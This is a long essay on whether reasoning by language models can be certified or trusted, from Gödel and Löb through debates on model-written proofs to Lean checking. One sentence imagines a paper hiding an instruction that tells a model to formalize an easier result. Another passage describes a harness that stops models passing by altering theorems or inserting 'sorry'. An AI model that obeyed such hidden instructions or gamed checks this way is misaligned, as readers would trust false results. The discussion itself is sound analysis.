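1. If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove "there is a proof of G". But G is equivalent to the negation of this, so the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G.
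2. The reasoning in step 1 is elementary, and a system like Peano arithmetic can carry it out. So it can prove "if this system is consistent, there is no proof of G", which amounts to "if this system is consistent, then G".
3. If the system could also prove that it is consistent, it could put the two together and prove G. By step 1, a consistent system can't do that.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway because, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. The theorem was a more serious problem for the mathematician David Hilbert's plan to prove the consistency of powerful systems by weaker methods that nobody doubted. ZFC, the set theory in which most of mathematics can be formalized, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and a weaker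 system cannot prove it either. A stronger system might, but anyone who doubts ZFC is unlikely to trust a stronger one.

Martin Löb found a closely related result in 1955. Everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true of the whole numbers, but the system can't in general prove this about itself, even one statement at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that the system can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A" only in the trivial case where it already proves A. It therefore can't guarantee in advance that a proof nobody has found yet will be correct, which Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes as a problem of self-trust.

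To see why, suppose a system proves "if the system proves A, then A". Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if the system proves S, then A".

1. If the system proves S, it can also prove that it does so. Putting this together with the content of S gives a proof of A.
2. The system can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if the system proves S, then it proves A". From our supposition, it can go on to "if the system proves S, then A".
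3. But this is equivalent to S, so the system has just proved S. By step 1, it therefore proves A.

LessWrong's *Löb's theorem* notes that the theorem gives Gödel's second theorem when A is "0 = 1". A system that proves "if the system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" in effect proves that it has no proof of 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then also prove 0 = 1.

These theorems are about what a particular system can derive. They don't show that nobody can know that arithmetic is consistent, though people often take them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the consistency of many systems can be established by a conclusive argument of another kind. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved the consistency of elementary arithmetic with a principle from outside it. Someone can question that principle, but this is a reason to examine it, not to think that arithmetic is unreliable. The system's inability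 to prove its own consistency doesn't make any theorem of arithmetic less secure either.

The theorems also assume a consistent formal system, and neither people nor language models clearly qualify. A model may affirm a statement on one try and deny it on the next. So Gödel and Löb prove, in an exact sense, only that an idealized reasoner that never contradicts itself cannot certify itself. That result makes it hard to see how real, fallible reasoners could do better by reasoning in the same way.

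### Whether people can see what machines cannot

The philosopher J. R. Lucas drew the opposite conclusion in 1961, that Gödel's work showed a difference between minds and machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his reasoning. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, which has a sentence G that the machine cannot prove. A person can see that G is true, so the person's mind is not that machine. If an engineer adds G to the machine's axioms, the result is a different machine with its own unprovable sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994, and drew further conclusions about consciousness and quantum physics. If Lucas is right, people have an insight into the soundness of reasoning that machines can never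 have, and the counter-argument that the two are in the same position fails.

The problem is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the person also has to know that the system is consistent. A person can plausibly know this about Peano arithmetic. But Lucas has to consider a system that supposedly describes all of the person's own mathematical reasoning, so the person has to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the 1961 article appeared.

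Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them, and that a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything. But a contradiction can go unnoticed for a long time, and a mind that used a paraconsistent logic could contain one without believing everything. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think. We may have to, but the assumption could still be false.

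Two other objections concern self-knowledge. To write down the sentence G for their own mind, a person would need an exact description of how that mind works. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that this description might be too complicated for anyone to grasp. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* adds that believing "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" is not enough, since the person would also need to know exactly which beliefs those are.

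C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and anyone else can consistently assert it. The example shows that a human, like a machine, can be unable to consistently assert a truth about himself. It also shows that an outsider's ability to assert that truth is not evidence of a superior mind.

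### An accurate system that cannot use its own accuracy

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's method to AI systems directly. Their paper, which also appeared at the FORC conference in 2026, uses three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may reply "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may base the assumption on proofs, on tests or on both, and it may be false.
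- A system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties. One problem they consider is deciding whether a given program is "well-behaved", meaning that it eventually stops on every input. Let A be an AI system that answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know", and suppose for now that A always stops and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs A on the program's own text, then loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

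One half of the proof shows that an accurate A has to answer "don't know". If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop forever, and if A answered "not well-behaved", the program would stop, so either answer would be wrong.

Yet the program is well-behaved, because A does not answer "well-behaved" and the program therefore stops at once. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to conclude that the program always stops, and so solve a problem that A can never solve.

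A more elaborate program makes the suppositions about A unnecessary. It takes as input another program P and a supposed record of A's work on P. If the record is not genuine, or does not end in "well-behaved", the program stops. Otherwise it runs P on the same input and puts the word "Not" in front of whatever P returns. If A is accurate, the program always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P stops. But if a genuine record ended with A calling this program well-behaved, then the program, given its own text and that record, would have to return its own output with an extra "Not" in front, which is impossible. So an accurate A cannot call this program well-behaved on any run, even if A makes random choices.

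Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, searching a network for a path, and checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. In another version, for any time limit, there is a program that provably does not stop within it, and the proof is short however long the limit is. An accurate A can establish that the program does not stop in time only by running for almost the full limit itself.

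The result still holds if A is allowed some errors. In a further theorem, Panigrahy and Sharan require only that A always stop and that it be calibrated. If A answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the true probability that the program halts must be within 0.25 of p, and a similar condition applies to "does not halt". The new program runs A on itself repeatedly to estimate p. It loops forever if the estimate is above one half and stops if it is below.

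| How often A answers "halts" | How often the program halts |
|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 1% |
| Exactly half the time | At most 10% |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | At least 99% |
| Never | At least 99% |

In every row but the last, the two figures are too far apart, so a calibrated A can never answer "halts", even though the program halts at least 99% of the time. The paper concludes that A always abstains, but the definition also allows A to answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time. In either case, A never gives the right answer.

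The proof shows only that A cannot solve problems built around A itself. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A successor to A could also solve the problem built around A, though there would be a new problem that the successor could not solve.

The person's advantage also comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate. Their proof shows that the program stops if A is accurate, and A could print the same conditional proof. If A is not accurate, the person's conclusion may be false. The argument does not depend on the person being human, because a second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could solve the problem equally well. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their theorem from the claims of Lucas and Penrose. The theorem shows a difference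 between A and any reasoner that assumes A is accurate, so it supports the view that a reasoner cannot certify itself but gives no reason to rank people above machines.

*Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Thomas, 2026) quotes a related remark from a 1947 lecture by Alan Turing: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Turing added that the theorems behind this remark do not limit a machine that does not claim to be infallible.

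### A different claim, that hallucination is inevitable

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) differs from this result in its conclusion, though the two are easy to confuse because both use a self-defeating construction. Xu and his coauthors imagine a world in which some computable function gives the correct answer to every question, and they define hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one. If a program can list all the models under consideration and number the questions, they can choose the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from those of models 1 and 2, and so on. Each model is then wrong about every question from its own number onward, so model 5 gets question 5 and all later questions wrong.

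In Xu's construction, the model has to answer, and "I don't know" counts as an error unless it happens to be the correct answer. Panigrahy and Sharan let the system abstain, so it may never make an error, but it cannot solve certain problems. Xu's correct answers are chosen only so that the models on the list get them wrong. They have nothing to do with history or algebra, and the theorem gives no error rate for questions about either. The theorem would also apply to a person if a program could reproduce that person's answers.

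### How an uncertified process can justify belief

Alvin Goldman's essay *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gives an account of justification, called reliabilism, under which people can be justified in believing the results of their reasoning even if they cannot certify it. Roughly, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not have to know or be able to prove that the process is reliable. For reasoning, which starts from other beliefs, Goldman requires that the process tend to yield true conclusions when its premises are true. A child who adds 7 and 5 and gets 12 can be justified in believing the answer without any view about the foundations of arithmetic.

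On this account, both regresses stop early. Justification depends on how reliable the original process is, so Hume's doubter does not need to complete an endless series of judgments about judgments. The Tortoise's opponent needs to follow a good rule, not hold another belief about it. Hume came close to this idea when he described reason as a kind of cause whose natural effect is truth. Millican argues that if we take this description seriously, we should judge methods of reasoning by how well they have worked.

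The account can apply to machines as well as people. When someone believes an answer because a model gave it, the relevant process includes both the model and the person's way of deciding when to rely on it. A person who accepts every answer the model gives is using a less reliable process than one who consults the same model only about subjects on which it does well.

Critics have found two serious problems with reliabilism. The first is that a process can be described in many ways, and its reliability depends on the description. "Asking a language model", "asking this model about algebra" and "asking this model for a proof longer than ten pages" could all describe the same event, and the theory needs some way to choose between them. The second comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a man with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. Many philosophers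 think the beliefs he forms this way are not justified. Someone who trusts a model without knowing anything about its record is in a similar position, even if the model is excellent. A modest response is to require some evidence of reliability, but not proof. People can often get such evidence by comparing a model's answers with known results.

People can't certify their own reasoning either, which answers Cheng's claim that the lack of a certificate disqualifies models in particular. However, if reliability is what matters, this doesn't show that models deserve as much trust as people. Two accountants may both be unable to certify their own reasoning, but if one makes a mistake in one tax return out of 1,000 and the other in one out of three, they don't deserve equal trust. Whether a model makes more or fewer mistakes than a mathematician has to be settled by measuring error rates in logic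 and mathematics, and the answer may differ between tasks.

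## The view that human proof earns a trust that model output does not

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that trust in a proof depends on more than how reliable its source is. They accept that mathematicians make mistakes, but hold that a mathematician's proof has support that a model's proof lacks. Its author uses words like "prime" and "plus" in the same way as its readers, and other mathematicians know from experience where such proofs tend to go wrong. In their view, greater accuracy would not give a model this support, so people could not have "proper mathematical justification" for believing a theorem merely because a model had produced a proof of it.

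### Mathematical justification and reliability

People can have an excellent reason to believe a theorem that isn't a mathematical one, such as the word of an expert. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check a very large number of cases, and philosophers began to argue about what kind of reason a computer's work gives for believing a theorem.

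Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had seen a proof of the four color theorem and that probably none ever would. He regarded the computer's work as an experiment, which meant that people knew the theorem only from empirical evidence. Programs and chips can also go wrong. When Tanswell and Berg were writing, Google's calculator gave 0 as the answer to 999,999,999,999,999 − 999,999,999,999,998. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that many traditional proofs also contain calculations, and that relying on these requires the empirical assumption that a person carried them out correctly.

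Philosophers have proposed several properties that might set mathematical proof apart from other evidence:

- A proof is surveyable if a rational agent can understand and verify it as a complete whole.
- A proof is transferable if considering each of its steps is enough to convince a relevant expert that the conclusion is true.
- A proof is fixable if experts could easily correct all its errors without doing any substantial new mathematics.

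The classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, has a proof of thousands of pages. No individual can survey it, and even mathematicians who worked on it believe that it contains many errors. They trust it because they think the errors are fixable. (Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, reports that the company Axiom has now formalized the classification in Lean.)

The Miller–Rabin test uses randomly chosen numbers to check whether a number is prime. A number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion. The test may well be more reliable than a proof of several thousand pages, but mathematicians don't count it as a proof. It isn't transferable, because a reader has to trust that whoever ran it chose the numbers independently of whether the number being tested is prime.

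Tanswell and Berg conclude that mathematical justification depends on more than reliability. That seems right about what mathematicians call a proof, but it doesn't show that a proof always gives a better reason for belief. Someone who had to bet on whether a large number was prime might sensibly prefer 20 rounds of a probabilistic primality test to a very long argument that only its author had read.

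Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that a short proof by a model can be surveyable and transferable. They also reject the argument that models are too unreliable, since students are unreliable too and still deserve credit for a correct proof. They have some sympathy for the objection that models have no intentions and so only imitate proving, but they expect most mathematicians would ignore it if the proofs were good. They therefore need an argument that applies even to a model with a perfect record.

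### Plus and quus

This argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He then defines an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. The person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic asks how they know that they meant addition in the past and not quus, which would make 5 the correct answer now. Their past answers don't help, because all of them fit both operations. Nor does a rule such as "count the two heaps together", because the skeptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

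Tanswell and Berg move the threshold to a number larger than any that people have used, and apply the example to training. A model learns from a finite set of examples that fits many different patterns, so a model that has passed every test might have learned a pattern that differs from addition in some case nobody has tried. With small numbers too, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it would write 5. It could misapply a definition or a rule of inference in the same way. So even a perfect record would make the next answer only probably right, as with the Miller–Rabin test.

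But Kripke's puzzle was originally about people. A child also learns to add from a limited number of examples, and no teacher can test every sum. Tanswell and Berg answer that they are not raising a general doubt about knowledge. They argue that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows people rarely learn different concepts from the same examples and are easily corrected when they do. Models, in their view, are more like an alien intelligence and already respond in ways people can't predict.

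This answer weakens the argument considerably. If long experience can show that people mean the same thing by "plus", long experience with models could provide similar evidence, and then the models' reliability matters. Shared biology gives a further reason to expect people to agree in untested cases, but the difference between people and models is then one of degree. Much of the evidence of strange behavior also comes from old models. Tanswell and Berg report that early models could prove that √2 is irrational but often failed with √3, and they cite a 2023 study that found GPT-4 inconsistent on logic puzzles.

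It also matters whether anyone reads the proof. If a model's odd concept leads it to write "2 + 2 = 5" on line 1,389, a reader can find the error. If the concept never produces a wrong line, the proof is correct. The quus argument is therefore a reason not to accept a model's conclusions unread, but not a reason to reject a proof that someone has checked. Tanswell and Berg agree that "a proof is a proof" if people can check it in the usual way, but they doubt that people can check a model's proof of any considerable complexity this way.

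### Whether people can check what models write

Tanswell and Berg borrow the term "reverse centaur" from the writer Cory Doctorow. Doctorow uses "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine, such as a chess grandmaster who trains with a computer. In a reverse centaur, the machine does the main work and the person watches for errors, like a driver monitoring a car's autopilot. People are bad at this because their attention lapses when errors are rare. Tanswell and Berg conclude that a model's mistakes will become harder to catch as the model becomes more reliable.

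That may be so, but people could still end up accepting fewer wrong proofs. Suppose that half of a weak model's proofs are wrong, and that an alert referee catches 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proofs, the referee accepts 50 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so 17% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If a better model gets only one proof in 100 wrong and a bored referee catches nothing, 1% of the accepted proofs are wrong.

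Tanswell and Berg also argue that models make mistakes in unexpected places. Some studies suggest that mathematicians often check a paper by considering its overall idea and whether its methods suit the problem, although eye-tracking experiments suggest they do read line by line. Referees can usually assume that a competent author has the routine parts right. A model might make an error in any line, and its fluent, professional style makes the error harder to notice.

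*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025) made this point about models in general. A person who makes mistakes in calculus will often answer other calculus questions with "I don't know", so human errors come in clusters and with some warning. Society's methods of catching mistakes work well on such errors. Schneier and Sanders wrote that models' errors were spread across all subjects, so a model might be as likely to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. They added that models' wrong answers sounded just as confident as their right ones.

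A referee may have time to check only the hardest fifth of a proof closely. The referee can then catch up to 90% of the mistakes if 90% of them are in that fifth, but at most 20% if they are spread evenly through the proof.

It is unclear how far this description fits the models of late 2026. Errors compound over a long argument, yet models now solve research problems with long proofs, so they must be making far fewer random blunders or repairing more of them. Overconfidence could last longer, because the usual ways of grading models reward guessing.

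There is little evidence about where the remaining errors fall. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that the more complex a proposition is, the more likely an AI's proof of it is to differ from the human one. The AI proofs also cited more distant earlier results, at an average distance of 111.2 compared with 86.3 for human proofs. These differences suggest that a referee's sense of what a normal proof looks like may be less useful for checking AI proofs, though they are differences in style, not accuracy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof assistant Lean, mentions that three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have been retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that human mathematicians also make often.

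Unfamiliar errors also have a possible benefit. If people and models tend to make mistakes in different places, each may catch some that the other would miss.

### Why formal translation may not close the gap

One response is to have a computer do the checking, since it does not get bored. In autoformalization, a language model translates an ordinary proof into a proof assistant's language, and the proof assistant checks the translated proof. Tanswell and Berg argue that this only moves the problem to the translation, because a language model produces that too.

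If the proof assistant rejects the translation, the original proof may still be valid, because most mistranslations would turn a valid proof into an invalid one. For the same reason, acceptance is more reassuring. But the model may have replaced the theorem with a trivial one, added an assumption or made the argument circular. A dishonest author could even hide an instruction in a paper telling the model to formalize an easier result. People could look for such problems, but formal proofs are hard to read, so Tanswell and Berg think the checker would again be a reverse centaur.

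Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, also warn that a successful check of a translation does not show that the original argument was correct. They are right, but often people mainly want to know whether the theorem is true. If a person states the theorem in the formal language, and a sound checker accepts a proof of it with no extra assumptions, the theorem is proved even if the formal proof looks nothing like the informal one. The person must understand the statement and its definitions but can leave the proof to the checker. Tanswell and Berg's objections apply mainly when a model also writes the statement, or when the aim is to validate a particular informal argument.

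### Proof as a social process

Human proofs also earn trust through other people's criticism. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that a proof is a message, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which the written proof is only one step. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues and, if they find it interesting and believable, writes it up and sends it to a journal. Readers who accept the proof restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use the theorem in other work. If this leads to no contradiction, everyone becomes more confident in the theorem. By 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty proofs of Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders.

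The proof alone deserves much less confidence. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four color theorem in 1879, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and his coauthors also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider its proof only when a third group's proof supported the Americans. De Millo and his coauthors conclude that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors.

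They were arguing against program verification, the use of formal logic to prove that a program meets its specification. They argued that nobody would want to read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so nobody would restate it, generalize it or borrow from it. They concluded that verification was "bound to fail" and could not affect anyone's confidence in a program. They added that people's requirements for a program are informal while the program itself is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other.

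The prediction about confidence turned out to be wrong. *QED at Large* (2020) describes how Xavier Leroy spent years verifying a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, and how this increased confidence in both the compiler and the software built with it. Leslie Lamport, who answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor* of the same journal, later wrote that it made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He thought it presented only the unrealistic form of verification that the most naive supporters of verification advocated.

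The objection about the informal step has held up better. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) restates it as a regress. Checking mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question requires a formal version of the question, which must itself match the informal one. The regress can end only when a person judges, without mechanical help, that some formal object means what was intended.

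### DeMillo and Lipton's return to the argument

After OpenAI released its 722 papers, *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applied the 1979 argument to mathematics that models produce. It makes three objections, which DeMillo and Lipton call specification, regress and utility.

DeMillo and Lipton show how a specification can go wrong with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Euler had assumed that there were no holes or hollows, and mathematicians took another century to work out a definition that excluded them. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a model's formal definitions could contain similar flaws, so a perfect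 formal proof might answer the wrong question.

The regress objection concerns who checks the checker. According to DeMillo and Lipton, anyone who accepts a machine-checked proof has to trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel, which is the small part of Lean that does the checking. They point out that Lean's kernel has had bugs. One let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that a second, independent checker also accepted the disproof.

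In their utility objection, DeMillo and Lipton assume for the sake of argument that the specification and the software are perfect. They argue that mathematicians would still learn from an unreadable proof only that a statement has been verified, and would gain no technique to use on another problem. They challenge AI companies to choose one important result and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, where mathematicians could question the definitions and the argument.

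Thomas Hales, a mathematician who defends formal proof, says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he cares instead about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". A formal proof serves this aim because software has checked it down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Hales lists several famous theorems that now have formal proofs, including the four color theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem. These proofs contradict DeMillo and Lipton's claim that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

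DeMillo and Lipton are also wrong to say that people have to trust the model's reasoning, because a sound checker's verdict on a proof doesn't depend on where the proof came from. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as evidence that the automated process is fragile, but according to Xena, the three retracted for a sign error had no Lean code. Those retractions are an argument for using a checker. The kernel bugs are a real problem, but the social process also fails, and it accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years.

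The specification objection is harder to answer. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that De Millo and his coauthors were right that mathematicians accept proofs through a social process, but wrong about where that process would lead. By 2026 mathematicians trusted the kernel to check proofs and instead questioned whether the formal statement expressed the intended theorem. People still have to judge that, but they no longer have to check every line of the proof.

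### Truth, justification and understanding

The utility objection applies whether or not the proof is correct. In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. Weatherall and Wolfson explain in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) that Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. People who consulted the oracle would learn truths, and would be justified in believing them if they knew its track record, but they would not understand why the statements were true.

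None of the arguments above shows that a theorem is less likely to be true because a model proved it. The quus argument concerns a way a model could go wrong, and Schneier and Sanders describe mistakes that people may fail to catch, but how often models go wrong is an empirical question.

In late 2026, after an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean without a readable account, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof justifies belief in the proper way only if people can understand and share it. A proof gives a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't rest on anyone's word, because a mathematician can in principle check it alone. Someone who accepts millions of lines of code because Lean passed them has a different kind of reason.

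An incomplete proof may still be a very good reason to believe a theorem. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own specialties. For example, a mathematician who uses the classification of finite simple groups without having read the thousands of pages of its proof is relying on others. The usual explanation of why incomplete proofs justify their conclusions is that mathematicians could in principle turn them into formal ones. Weatherall and Wolfson disagree. They think ordinary proofs can be formalized because logicians designed formal systems to fit the proofs that mathematicians already accepted, so a formal version is generally not what justifies the theorem.

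The case against unreadable proofs is strongest when it concerns understanding. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight. Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. Some failed proofs have taught mathematicians a great deal.

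But a proof can be understandable even if no person wrote it, and many human proofs explain little. An obscure proof can also be made clearer after it first appears. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. Formal methods may help with this. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's main mathematical library, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalizing it themselves.

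## The view that an outside checker can supply the guarantee

People who hold this view agree that nothing inside a language model certifies its conclusions. They let the model propose any number of answers and accept only those that a sound checker passes. The guarantee then applies to the model and checker together. Cheng's objection that a model applies no criterion of validity doesn't undermine this guarantee, because the checker applies one to every accepted answer.

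The checker has to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. High accuracy isn't enough, especially on hard problems, where right answers are rare. Suppose a model gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts, and a fallible judge accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts one right answer and about ten wrong ones. It judges about 99% of the attempts correctly, yet about ten in eleven of the answers it accepts are wrong.

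### A model that proposes and critics that decide

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory tested models on wrong chains of thought, proposed a design of this kind for planning problems. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that large language models (LLMs) can neither plan nor check plans by themselves but are good at suggesting candidates. Their design works as follows:

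1. An expert, with a model's help, writes a formal description of the domain, which lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. The user then fills in the details of the particular problem, also with a model's help.
2. The model proposes a plan.
3. A translator, which can itself be a language model, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
4. "Hard" critics check whether the plan is correct, for example whether each action's requirements hold when its turn comes and whether the resources suffice. "Soft" critics, which can be language models, assess matters such as style and the user's preferences.
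5. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

People take no part in the loop from step 2 to step 5. Reading every attempt would take too long, and a person who keeps prompting a model may steer it toward the answer without noticing.

The system is sound if every plan it returns is correct, which depends only on the hard critics. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, which depends on whether the model ever suggests one. In a domain of stacked blocks, GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems on single tries, while a model with up to 15 rounds of feedback from a plan checker solved 82%. When unfamiliar words disguised the same domain, the model with feedback solved only about 10%, because it rarely came up with a plausible plan. The few plans the system did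 return had still passed the same check. These success rates come from old models. A better model could find more plans, but soundness would still depend only on the hard critics.

The checker compares a plan with the formal description of the domain. If the description omits that trucks need fuel, a plan in which a truck runs out of fuel will pass. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore have people review any description that a model helps to write.

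Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, ran a similar loop on mathematics. They asked 14 models to prove formally stated theorems in Lean. When Lean rejected a proof, the model received the error messages and tried again, for up to 32 attempts in total. The best model proved 92% of a sample of 50 problems, mostly from competitions.

Klingner and colleagues' program extracted only the proof from the model's output and attached it to the original statement, so the model could not pass by changing the theorem. The program also rejected any proof containing "sorry", a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof and lets unfinished code compile.

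Compared with 32 independent attempts, feedback from the error messages raised the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points on the competition problems but lowered it by 1.4 points on problems that resemble research mathematics. The guarantee is the same with or without this feedback, because it comes from the final check.

### How Lean checks a proof

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows by modus ponens from two earlier ones. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) remarks that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has submitted an article whose proofs strictly follow this definition. Ordinary proofs leave out many of the steps it requires. A proof assistant is software that makes fully formal proofs practical by filling in most of the small steps.

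Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every expression has a type. The expression 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions that have that type. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any statements A and B, if "A and B" is true, then "B and A" is true. The second line is the proof term, which is a function. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof a of A and a proof b of B, and the function takes this pair and returns it in the opposite order. Lean's kernel works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. If the author had forgotten to swap the pair, the function would return a proof of A where the statement requires a proof of B, and the kernel would reject it. In modus ponens,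 a proof of "if A then B" is likewise a function, and applying it to a proof of A gives a proof of B.

Slides by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, include a failed proof that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so the proof must give such a k and prove the equation. The proof on the slide uses k = 2, which Lean rejects because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, but Lean would accept the proof with k = 1.

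People and models usually write tactics rather than whole proof terms. Tactics are commands, such as "simplify this expression", that run programs to build the term. These programs can be long and full of bugs, and a language model may have chosen the commands by guesswork, but the kernel still checks the resulting term. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The kernel's size matters because, in principle, only its errors can let a false theorem through, and people can read a small program closely, test it and write a second version to compare it with.

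So a proof term is a certificate, and if a sound kernel accepts it, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms by Lean's rules. Most mathematicians learned set theory as their foundation, not type theory. Hales reassures them by citing a 1997 paper by B. Werner, which shows how to translate standard set theory into a type theory of Lean's kind. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory, but he had to add axioms about "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. A contradiction in that version of type theory would therefore give a contradiction in set theory with these added axioms.

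### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena offers this version in Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is the type of natural numbers. The statement is subtly false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, but a sound kernel would never accept a proof of it.

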